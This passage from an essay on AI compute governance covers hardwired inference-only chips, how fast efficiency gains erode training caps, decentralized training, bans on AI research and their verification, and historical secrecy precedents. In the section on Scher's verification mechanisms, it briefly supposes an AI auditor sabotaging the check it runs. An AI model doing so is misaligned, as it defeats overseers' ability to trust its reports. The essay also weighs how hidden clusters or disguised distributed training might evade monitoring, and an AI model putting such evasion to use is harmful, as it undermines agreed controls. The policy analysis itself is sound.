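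Such chips exist on a small scale. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites press reports that Taalas built Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, into a chip that produces up to 17,000 tokens per second, and that AMD bought the company in August 2026. At that speed, the boiler letter would take about three hundredths of a second. Frontier models are much larger. At 8 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips working together quickly.

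A flexible inference-only chip would be more useful than a model-specific one, but harder to secure. If it accepts any approved model, it must recognise which models are approved, and inspectors must trust the circuit that does so. It must also be extremely bad at training, because an owner could combine many chips. If each chip could train at 1% of the speed of an H100, ten million of them would have the training power of 100,000 H100s.

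Inspectors would still have to check that factories built the approved design and nothing else. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved research problem. But a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so checking a design there should be easier than monitoring every job in every data centre for ten years.

### Replacing the old chips

The plan needs checks on chip use during the changeover to inference-only chips, because existing chips can be used for training and mass production of a new kind commonly takes years to begin. Fithian says governments would have to register the vast majority of training-capable chips and verify, with tools still under development, that they were not being used for training. Owners would give up these chips as inference-only ones became available, so the plan relies on imperfect checks for a limited time rather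 than for the whole pause.

Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts a chip's useful life at one to three years, partly because heat and electrical stress damage heavily used chips and partly because newer chips make older ones uneconomic. The second reason would weaken if nobody were making better training chips. Some chips also last much longer. Companies were still renting out Nvidia's A100 in 2025, five years after its launch.

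Waiting for chips to fail would not be enough. If a third of the remaining chips failed each year, a stock of 20 million would fall to about 2.6 million after five years and 350,000 after ten. Those 350,000 could still be enough for a frontier training run if someone collected them, and chips kept in storage would wear out more slowly. Owners would therefore have to hand in working chips, and inspectors would have to check each chip's serial number against the register before destroying it.

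Owners would be more willing to cooperate if the replacements were cheap. Replacing 20 million H100s at the mid-2025 price would cost roughly $600 billion. An inference-only chip might do the same work for much less, because it can leave out hardware used only for training. Model-specific chips have been a poor investment so far because developers replace frontier models often, but Mint argues that a pause would remove this problem. A pause could also leave the developers of the approved models with a protected monopoly, which the paper says governments would have to regulate.

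Scientists who need training-capable chips would lose access to them in ordinary data centres. The authors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use such chips for declared work that others could inspect. Inspectors would again face the problem of checking how chips are used, but only in a few places whose users had agreed to openness.

### Why the authors expect a decade

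Their estimate depends mainly on how much hardware someone would need to get ahead. Fithian says training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. According to the authors, training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Someone who cheated would have to obtain those chips and disguise the work throughout, which is much harder than hiding a short run on a few racks.

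Their second argument is that a successful changeover makes the pause harder to abandon. Under an ordinary ban on training, companies keep their chips and could resume training within days if the agreement collapsed. After a hardwired pause, a government that changed its mind would first have to make new training chips, and the supply chain is so concentrated that others would probably notice. They also argue that because governments deal with each other repeatedly, one tempted by a quick gain would have to weigh it against what it would later lose if the agreement collapsed.

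Fithian also points out that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because China could still attempt a training run as large as Astra's. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is probably several times what OpenAI used to train Astra, even though OpenAI's chips were newer. Such a run would take a noticeable share of China's chips away from other work.

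The pause would not stop every improvement in AI. Holliday says the new chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through training new models, but existing models could still get better harnesses or more time to reason, and they could help people design future training methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes that if a model already in use turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to control inference instead. Chips that accept only approved models would help with that, but approval would require safety testing that nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

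The estimate of a decade or more depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If developers could train an Astra-level model with a tenth of the computation, about 10,000 chips of the same kind could do in four to six months what had taken more than 100,000. A leftover stock of chips that was too small to break the pause when it began might then be large enough.

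## How long would a limit hold as AI methods improve?

Developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. This gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from better training data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as the 2020 model GPT-3, but does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge.

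A fixed cap on training compute permits more capable models each year as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency triples annually, a developer who keeps to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP can, after one year, train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the cap was set. After five years, the developer can train one that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How long a cap lasts

Let G be the size of a past frontier run divided by the cap, and let r be the factor by which efficiency improves each year. After t years, a legal run achieves as much as a run rᵗ times larger would have achieved at the start. It matches the past run when rᵗ = G, so

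t = ln(G) / ln(r).

The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so G = 500. If efficiency triples each year, it grows 500-fold in about 5.7 years (t = ln 500 / ln 3).

The table repeats the calculation for four published rates and shows when someone could match the same run on hardware that the draft leaves unmonitored. At the speed used earlier, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, and one performs about 1.3 × 10²².

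| Yearly gain in efficiency | Legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 chips running for a year | One chip running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 7.1 years | 9.6 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 4.4 years | 5.9 years |
| 16× | 2.2 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

The rate of improvement matters much more than the exact size of the past run. If that run had been ten times larger, the cap would last 2.1 years longer at the slowest rate and about seven months longer at the fastest.

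The ten-year hardwired pause has the same weakness. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, a job that first needed 100,000 chips would need only two after a decade.

Supporters of caps fear worse outcomes than a new model matching one from 2025, and the formula can't be used to predict when a legal model would become dangerous. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP already allows training runs the size of that 2025 model's. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, the cap would allow a model that would take 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train with today's methods, and nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence.

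### Where the rates come from

The lowest rate, about 3× a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights and the amount of text it trained on. They then let each weight and each token count for more as the years passed, and looked for the rate that best fitted models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate alongside two similar figures, a guess of about 4× from Amodei and an estimate of 3× based on the falling price of using open-weight models.

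A later study by Ho and others at Epoch estimated 6× with its main method and 10× and 20× with two alternatives. The study included some gains from post-training, the further training that follows the main run.

The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI agreement. He used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten common tests. For each score level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them, then fitted a line to these to estimate how fast the requirement was falling. The results ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. The median was 16×, and an average weighted by his own judgement of the data was about 60×.

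A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable, but still expected the computation needed to match one strong DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold in a year. Scher's best guess was 20×, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2× and 200×.

These studies partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues' figure of 3× leaves out post-training, which has improved a lot since developers began training models to reason. Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a level somebody has already reached, which is easier partly because they can train on the stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the model it was trained to imitate, with about 3% of the training computation.

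The rate of improvement under a cap might therefore change over time. Under the MIRI draft, legal developers could learn from existing frontier models and might approach their level at roughly Scher's rates. They would then have no stronger models to learn from. Legal models might catch up with the models of 2025 in the 1.5 years shown in the table, but they would probably take much longer to improve by the same factor again.

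All the estimates are very uncertain. Epoch puts the 95% range for the 3× figure at 1.5× to 64×, wide enough to include every rate in the table. One reason is that studies often assume every company has equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption might lead one of the studies to overstate the growth rate by as much as nine times. Epoch's article, written by someone who worked on some of these studies, gives a guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. At that rate the MIRI cap would last 2.7 years, with a range of about 1.6 to 9.

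### Would a cap slow the improvements too?

The formula assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. Defenders of caps can reply that a cap may slow this improvement, because researchers need computation to test new methods and some methods give large gains only in large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found some support for this. They removed well-known improvements from small language models and measured how much more computation the models then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested made less than a twofold difference individually, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference.

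They then compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the larger models of 2023. They estimated that two changes that help more as models grow, the transformer and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of text, produced 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

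If so, much of the progress that seemed to come from many successive discoveries came from applying more and more computation to two of them. A cap would stop that growth in computation, and efficiency might then improve far more slowly than the table assumes.

This evidence is suggestive but rather weak. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions are about models trained with at least ten thousand times as much. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the effects of better data or post-training. Epoch's author suspects that better data explains most of the recent gains, since models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation.

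Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation it took to discover 36 improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or on no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter took almost no computation, and several of those were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about hardware controls, citing DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model from a company with restricted access to chips.

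Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests in larger models. His figures therefore understate the computation that discovery took, although researchers who had less computation would presumably waste less of it. The amount needed is also growing. If the trend continued, the median discovery in 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap would then hinder discovery more.

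The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The transformer was the most valuable improvement that Gundlach and colleagues examined, yet Barnett estimates that the original experiments took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine. The MIRI cap would allow 25,000 times as much in one training run. A cap would probably slow progress, because developers could no longer gain from scale alone and would find it harder to tell which ideas work in large models. But a small team with legal hardware could still discover an improvement as valuable as the transformer. Scher and colleagues use a lower estimate of the transformer's value, but even that equals about two years of average progress. Another jump of that size could shorten the time a cap remains effective, with little warning.

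AI systems might also do more of this research themselves. *The Closing Window* warns that a model capable of automating AI research could find better methods through inference alone, which a cap on training doesn't limit.

Even some supporters of very strict limits don't expect computation to remain a bottleneck. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would forbid individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that AI's need for enormous computing power "won't last forever". Even if nobody built another large model, people could learn enough about how the existing ones work to design something more efficient.

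### Training across many sites

Better methods can also make hardware easier to hide. In ordinary training, chips exchange their proposed adjustments to the model after every batch of text, so they need very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

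A method called DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites by letting each one train alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its adjustments to the model. Sites can also round these adjustments more coarsely or send only the largest. Training this way is less efficient. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre.

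By December 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest frontier runs used. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in 2026, still puts the record at about 0.1% of the frontier. The compute used in internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks better engineering could make frontier-size runs over the internet technically possible, but doubts that the small companies and volunteers involved will gather enough chips this decade.

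The 0.1% figure is more reassuring under Aguirre's cap than under the MIRI cap. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it comes to 5 × 10²³, which is far below Aguirre's cap but half of the MIRI cap. Five unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s each could together reach the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and about eight would make up for the lost efficiency. The MIRI draft would treat these as one oversized cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were working together. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though it adds that skilled evaders might disguise the traffic.

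Large companies could also divide a run among their own data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers alongside community projects. This is less of a problem for inspectors. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Each site would need about 800 megawatts, which is very hard to hide.

Someone might try to train a frontier model on phones and laptops. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's team estimates that this would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A government might conceivably recruit that many devices, but not in secret. Better methods would reduce the number needed. If methods improved 3× a year, training the same model after five years would take only 0.02 to 0.04% of today's devices. Growth in consumer hardware matters much less, since at current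 rates the world's supply wouldn't double until the mid-2030s.

### Models that people already have

A cap on new training does not affect models that people have already downloaded. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and a few chips can run such a model.

How much a cap can prevent therefore depends on which models developers have released before it starts. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held, which implies that they lag the frontier by roughly a year. The US government had temporarily banned Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public. If the forecast is right, anyone would already be able to download a model of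 similar ability by the time a cap was introduced in 2028.

People could also improve the models they had downloaded. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, in about six months.

Small models are improving too. In Scher's data, a 2025 model with only 1.2 billion weights scored at least 25 on the test index, while the original GPT-4, the best system of early 2023, scored 21.5. The smaller model's score probably exaggerates its general ability, because its developers may have tuned it to do well on common tests. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 2.4 gigabytes, which is small enough to run on a recent phone.

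### What the brain suggests

The human brain gives a very rough idea of how little hardware human-level AI might eventually need. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared several ways to estimate the brain's computing power, such as counting the signals that pass between its cells. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

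Carlsmith's central estimate is about the peak speed of one H100, so one chip might be fast enough. If the requirement were 10²¹ operations per second, it would take a million chips. The program would also need enough memory. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections between its cells, and a program that stored one byte for each would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s. A more efficient program might need much less.

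The same estimate also applies to learning. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years, which happens to equal the MIRI cap. This makes it hard to be confident that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a machine with human abilities. But the comparison leaves out everything that evolution contributed before birth, so it doesn't show that a legal training run could produce such a machine.

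The brain is a good reason to doubt that a hardware limit could work forever, but it doesn't help predict when the limit would fail. Its example doesn't show whether or when anyone will find the right software, and a machine that works quite differently from a brain might need far more computation or far less.

### Lowering the cap or accepting a delay

To keep preventing the same models, a regulator would have to lower the cap as fast as methods improved. If methods improved 3× a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which one H100 can perform in four months. At 16× a year, it would have to fall to about 10¹⁸, which one H100 can perform in about 40 minutes.

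The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink as well. If methods became 3× more efficient each year, one chip could do the work that took 16 chips two and a half years earlier. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their draft also restricts research into more efficient methods.

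The alternative is to leave the cap where it is and accept that it only delays more capable AI. A delay of a few years could be very valuable if people used it to learn how to control such systems. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent people from training models even as capable as those of 2025 for 20 years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 36% a year. The slowest rate in the table implies an improvement of 200% a year.

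## Can research on AI be forbidden?

Better training methods weaken a cap on computation. With eight H100s, researchers could have discovered about half of the methods Barnett examined. A small team could do such work in a rented office, write it up in a few pages, and send it to someone with enough chips to use it. A strict cap might even encourage such work. Barnett suggests that researchers short of computation would turn to ideas that need less of it, and those ideas would be the most useful for building AI under a cap.

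Scher and colleagues would forbid some research as well as large training runs. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that AI would otherwise keep improving through better methods. They also worry that an alternative to deep learning, the approach behind today's models, might need far less computation from the start. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that more efficient methods exist.

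### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips, better ways to manufacture them, and methods for training across scattered sites or staying under the FLOP thresholds. Some of these rules are mainly meant to keep inspections effective. For example, more efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them is easier to hide.

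Governments would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A professor could break the rule by explaining a forbidden method in a lecture, even if nobody there owned an AI chip. Scher and colleagues made the list this broad to cover work divided among countries, such as when a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third.

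Research for particular uses would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. The draft mentions drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate models and robots for specific tasks.

The treaty's technical body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country. It would divide restricted work into prohibited research and controlled research, which could continue while governments monitor it. Researchers could ask the division to clarify or move the boundary. As with the FLOP thresholds, an emergency change could take effect immediately for 30 days. After that, it would need approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto.

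Each country would set its own penalties. It would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and give them a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident.

The text is unclear about whether the ban covers improvements to finished models. Its definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as better prompts, but its commentary says the ban should cover advances in inference. A better harness, like the one that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, could be either banned or allowed.

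### A method that is both safer and cheaper

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train models so that each group of weights handles one recognisable subject. An inspector could find the group that deals with nerve agents, test it, and perhaps remove it. The groups also interfere with each other less, so training a model to the same level takes 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

Training the 70-billion-parameter model would then take 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴, putting it under the MIRI cap. At the slowest published rate of progress, a tenfold saving would take about two years, so the draft would restrict the method. But safety researchers badly want methods like this, and the treaty's inspectors would too, because they have to judge whether a model shows worrying abilities.

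The researcher can't publish only the part about inspection, because the same instructions produce both benefits. Her intentions make no difference either, since a developer who wanted only to save compute would run the same code. The Research Controls division could classify the method as controlled, let a few monitored teams use it, and cut the training cap tenfold to compensate. That would work until the method leaked, after which an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could do the work of 160.

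Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want. The method, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training, later helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT.

Opponents of a halt sometimes argue that safety research depends on progress at the frontier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it. This is a good reply for research that studies or uses existing models, but not for safety methods that are themselves advances in capability. The drafters can't prohibit everything near the boundary between safety and capability research, because one of their suggested conditions for ending the halt is a safety field that has been solving such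 problems for years.

### What makes research visible

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that people had stopped doing forbidden research, but leaves open which research to forbid. He considers three kinds of violators: secret state projects, well-known companies that mostly obey the law, and academics or small groups who may act out of conviction.

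AI researchers need chips to run experiments, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. However, many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need larger tests, which are easier to detect.

The number of people to watch depends on who counts as a researcher. The MIRI draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and up to tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people matter for frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many, but monitoring tens of millions would be mass surveillance.

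A ban would reduce research even if no one were caught breaking it, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

How long a cap would last depends heavily on that guess. For the MIRI cap to hold back models like those of 2025 for 20 years, efficiency would have to improve, on a logarithmic scale, at no more than 28% of the slowest published rate or 8% of the fastest. If progress fell in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10% of its current level would be enough at most of those rates. But progress probably wouldn't fall that far, because researchers now duplicate much of each other's work, and the people most willing to break the law might include some of the most determined.

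### Scher's 28 ways of checking

Scher lists 28 mechanisms and groups them by target. Eight help to find covert projects, 12 apply to organisations that have declared that they are likely to do sensitive work, five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. He informally ranks the mechanisms within each group by their benefits and drawbacks. Five of the 28, such as leaders publicly urging people to comply, are not verification in the usual sense.

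He ranks whistleblowers first for finding covert projects. Governments could pay them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, offering 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Ordinary intelligence work comes next, although AI research is harder to spot than a weapons programme because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace. International search warrants rank in the middle. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

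Lie detectors and sting operations rank lowest in this group. Scher thinks even an unreliable lie detector could suggest whom to investigate further, but it would produce many false leads. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers work on a secret project, and a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 16 of the 20, along with about 2,000 innocent researchers.

For declared organisations, Scher's first choice is an AI system that reads all their code and experiment logs and reports only suspected violations, so that human inspectors don't see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to ensure that the company showed it everything and that nobody could trick it. The system might also try to sabotage the check, and untrustworthy AI is the danger the treaty is meant to guard against. Human auditors could work alongside it, much as inspectors have been stationed full-time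 at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could also have several employees from different departments regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was taking place. That would be cheap, but Scher thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

The most promising check on declared chips is to review the training code on large clusters for unfamiliar methods. A small team might discover a new method on hidden chips, but it would prefer to use it on a large cluster, and inspectors would be monitoring nearly all of those. The review could therefore catch research they had missed earlier, though not if the violator also had a large secret data centre. Scher ranks restricting chips to approved models last in this group, partly because nobody can reliably show that a model is unable to do forbidden research. The closest precedent is copy protection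 on digital media, which has a poor record.

Scher thinks the hardest problem is a data centre that inspectors don't know about, since people could use it to run experiments and AI systems that do research. He also warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

### Nuclear secrets

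Physicists restricted their own publications before any government asked them to. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, began urging colleagues to withhold results on nuclear fission because he feared that Germany would use them to build a bomb. His first attempts failed, partly because French physicists didn't agree to it. But American scientists withheld several important papers in 1940 and then set up a committee to review others before publication, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*.

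One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy worked strikingly well here, although its success also depended on the Germans' mistake.

After World War II, Congress tried to write a law that left basic science free and restricted only technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted nearly all information about atomic energy. Under the Act, such information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Quist calls this information "born classified".

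The journalist Howard Morland tested the system in 1979. He had no security clearance or access to restricted data, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, but he figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and wrote an article for *The Progressive*. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), district judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from disclosing any restricted data in the article. He thought that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

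According to Middle Tennessee State University's account, the government dropped the case within months, after another amateur, Charles Hansen, described the secret in a letter to a senator and a newspaper printed it. The magazine published Morland's article that November.

Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear knowledge but didn't prevent it. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in 1949. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, partly because a country that understands the design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large and hard to hide. Treaties and inspections have also helped limit the spread of weapons, mostly by controlling those materials.

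### Cryptography, DNA and cloning

Cryptography had no such bottleneck. For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, so American companies often sold weaker versions abroad. In 1993 the government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device that would let officials with legal authority decode messages. The chip was defunct by 1996, and the government dropped most of its export controls over the next few years. The mathematics was already public, anyone could run encryption software on an ordinary computer, and businesses needed strong encryption for online payments. Some courts were beginning to treat computer code as speech. The controls weakened commercial products for years but didn't keep strong encryption from people who wanted it.

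Biologists had more success restricting research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules that matched safety precautions to the estimated risk and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. But the general pause lasted less than a year, and its purpose was to find a safe way to continue. Researchers gave up very little by obeying, and the rules loosened as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than they had feared.

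Limits on human cloning have lasted longer. After the birth of Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a baby. Governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, so the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person exists. The law is only part of the reason. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, few people want a cloned child, and most scientists consider the idea unethical.

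A related case suggests that a professional consensus may not prevent research when the procedure is easier. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create twins with edited genes, despite broad agreement in his profession that no one should. The world found out after the twins were born, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

| Research | People able to do it | Visible equipment | Professional agreement | Commercial gain given up |
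|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few at first | Yes, large plants | Strong in wartime | Little |
| Cryptography | Many | No | Mostly opposed to controls | Large |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Few | Some | Strong | Little at first |
| Human cloning | Few | Little | Strong | Little |
| Frontier AI | Perhaps tens of thousands | Yes for large runs, no for small experiments | Divided | Very large |

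The more successful limits applied to few people and involved little money, and scientists largely supported them, at least at first. Visible equipment mattered most for nuclear weapons, where the stakes were high enough for governments to keep trying.

AI research resembles the nuclear case when an idea needs a large training run, because governments can look for the chips, but it is much more like cryptography when an idea needs only eight chips and a clever researcher. Experts disagree about a ban. Many signed the Statement on Superintelligence, while others build frontier models.

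Commercial pressure is probably the greatest difference from Asilomar. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for the market before planned share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but a weaker one against a law that binds every competitor, since none would fall behind the others by obeying. Companies with so much to lose would, however, lobby hard against such a law and look for gaps in it.

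### When AI does the research

All these precedents concern human researchers, but AI systems are beginning to take over some of the work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, though this doesn't measure how many of the ideas were Claude's. Anthropic said in a September post that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. The companies reported all these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led.

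If AI agents continue to do more of the research, a limit on chips will increasingly limit research too. An agent needs chips both to operate and to run its experiments, so a company with half the chips could run roughly half as many agents. A cap on training alone wouldn't restrict the agents, so governments would have to limit chips or check what AI systems were working on.

Scher suggests using classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, to look for forbidden research in the prompts and outputs on monitored chips. People might object less to monitoring AI agents than to monitoring scientists. But the same chips also process ordinary customers' requests, so the classifiers would have to scan those too, including private text such as a tenant's letter about her boiler.

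Small clusters would become more dangerous. At the speed used earlier, one chip running a model with 100 billion weights could produce about 2,000 tokens a second. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could run 640 agents at once. Memory limits would probably reduce that number a lot, and the agents' experiments would need some of the chips. But even 60 capable agents would be a research group that worked day and night.

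Such a group would also be harder to discover. Secret AI research now usually requires both experts and chips. With capable enough agents, it might require only chips, and few people would then be able to report it.

Scher would prefer to prevent the development of AI systems that can do this research. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of research ability. That would probably also make new models worse at ordinary programming. If the laboratories' figures are even roughly right, capable models already exist, so this rule may no longer be enough on its own. Governments would then also have to stop those models from spreading, and Scher doubts that companies could stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights.

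## Would enforcement reach people's own computers?

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and its drafters don't want inspectors in people's homes. Some critics think enforcing a limit on AI would reach into homes anyway. The computer scientist Julian Togelius argues in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023) that any effective limit would require surveillance of personal computers.

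### From many methods to everyone's computer

Togelius observes that AI is a loose collection of methods and that researchers often get the same result in different ways. A program can plan, for example, by searching a tree of possible moves or by evolving a population of candidate plans. Nobody knows which method will produce the next advance, so a law against one kind of model would push developers towards another. If the law limited the number of weights, they might use many small models that communicate, or keep the system's knowledge in ordinary text and databases.

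Togelius's next premise is that any of these methods can run on an ordinary computer. Today's systems mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which laptops and phones can do too, and people could split a large job among many machines. He concludes that an effective law would need an agency to watch what everyone computes and stop whatever it currently defines as advanced AI. Since people now write, talk and read through computers, he considers this worse than anything the Stasi did. He also sees no credible threat to humanity from AI, but someone who fears AI could accept every step of the argument.

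The early steps of the argument are strong against a limit on weights or on a particular design, but much weaker against a cap on FLOP, which limits the amount of arithmetic whatever the method. The step to personal computers is weak for now, because a machine that can run a method in principle may be far too slow to matter. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card of 2025, is about a fifth as fast as an H100, so one card would need roughly 400 years to reach the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

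Many machines working together would need less time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require total control of distributed computing. The paper treats this as the strongest sceptical position. It warns that if distributed training keeps growing, inspectors could within a decade be unable to detect large training runs.

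### Computers that refuse to run a program

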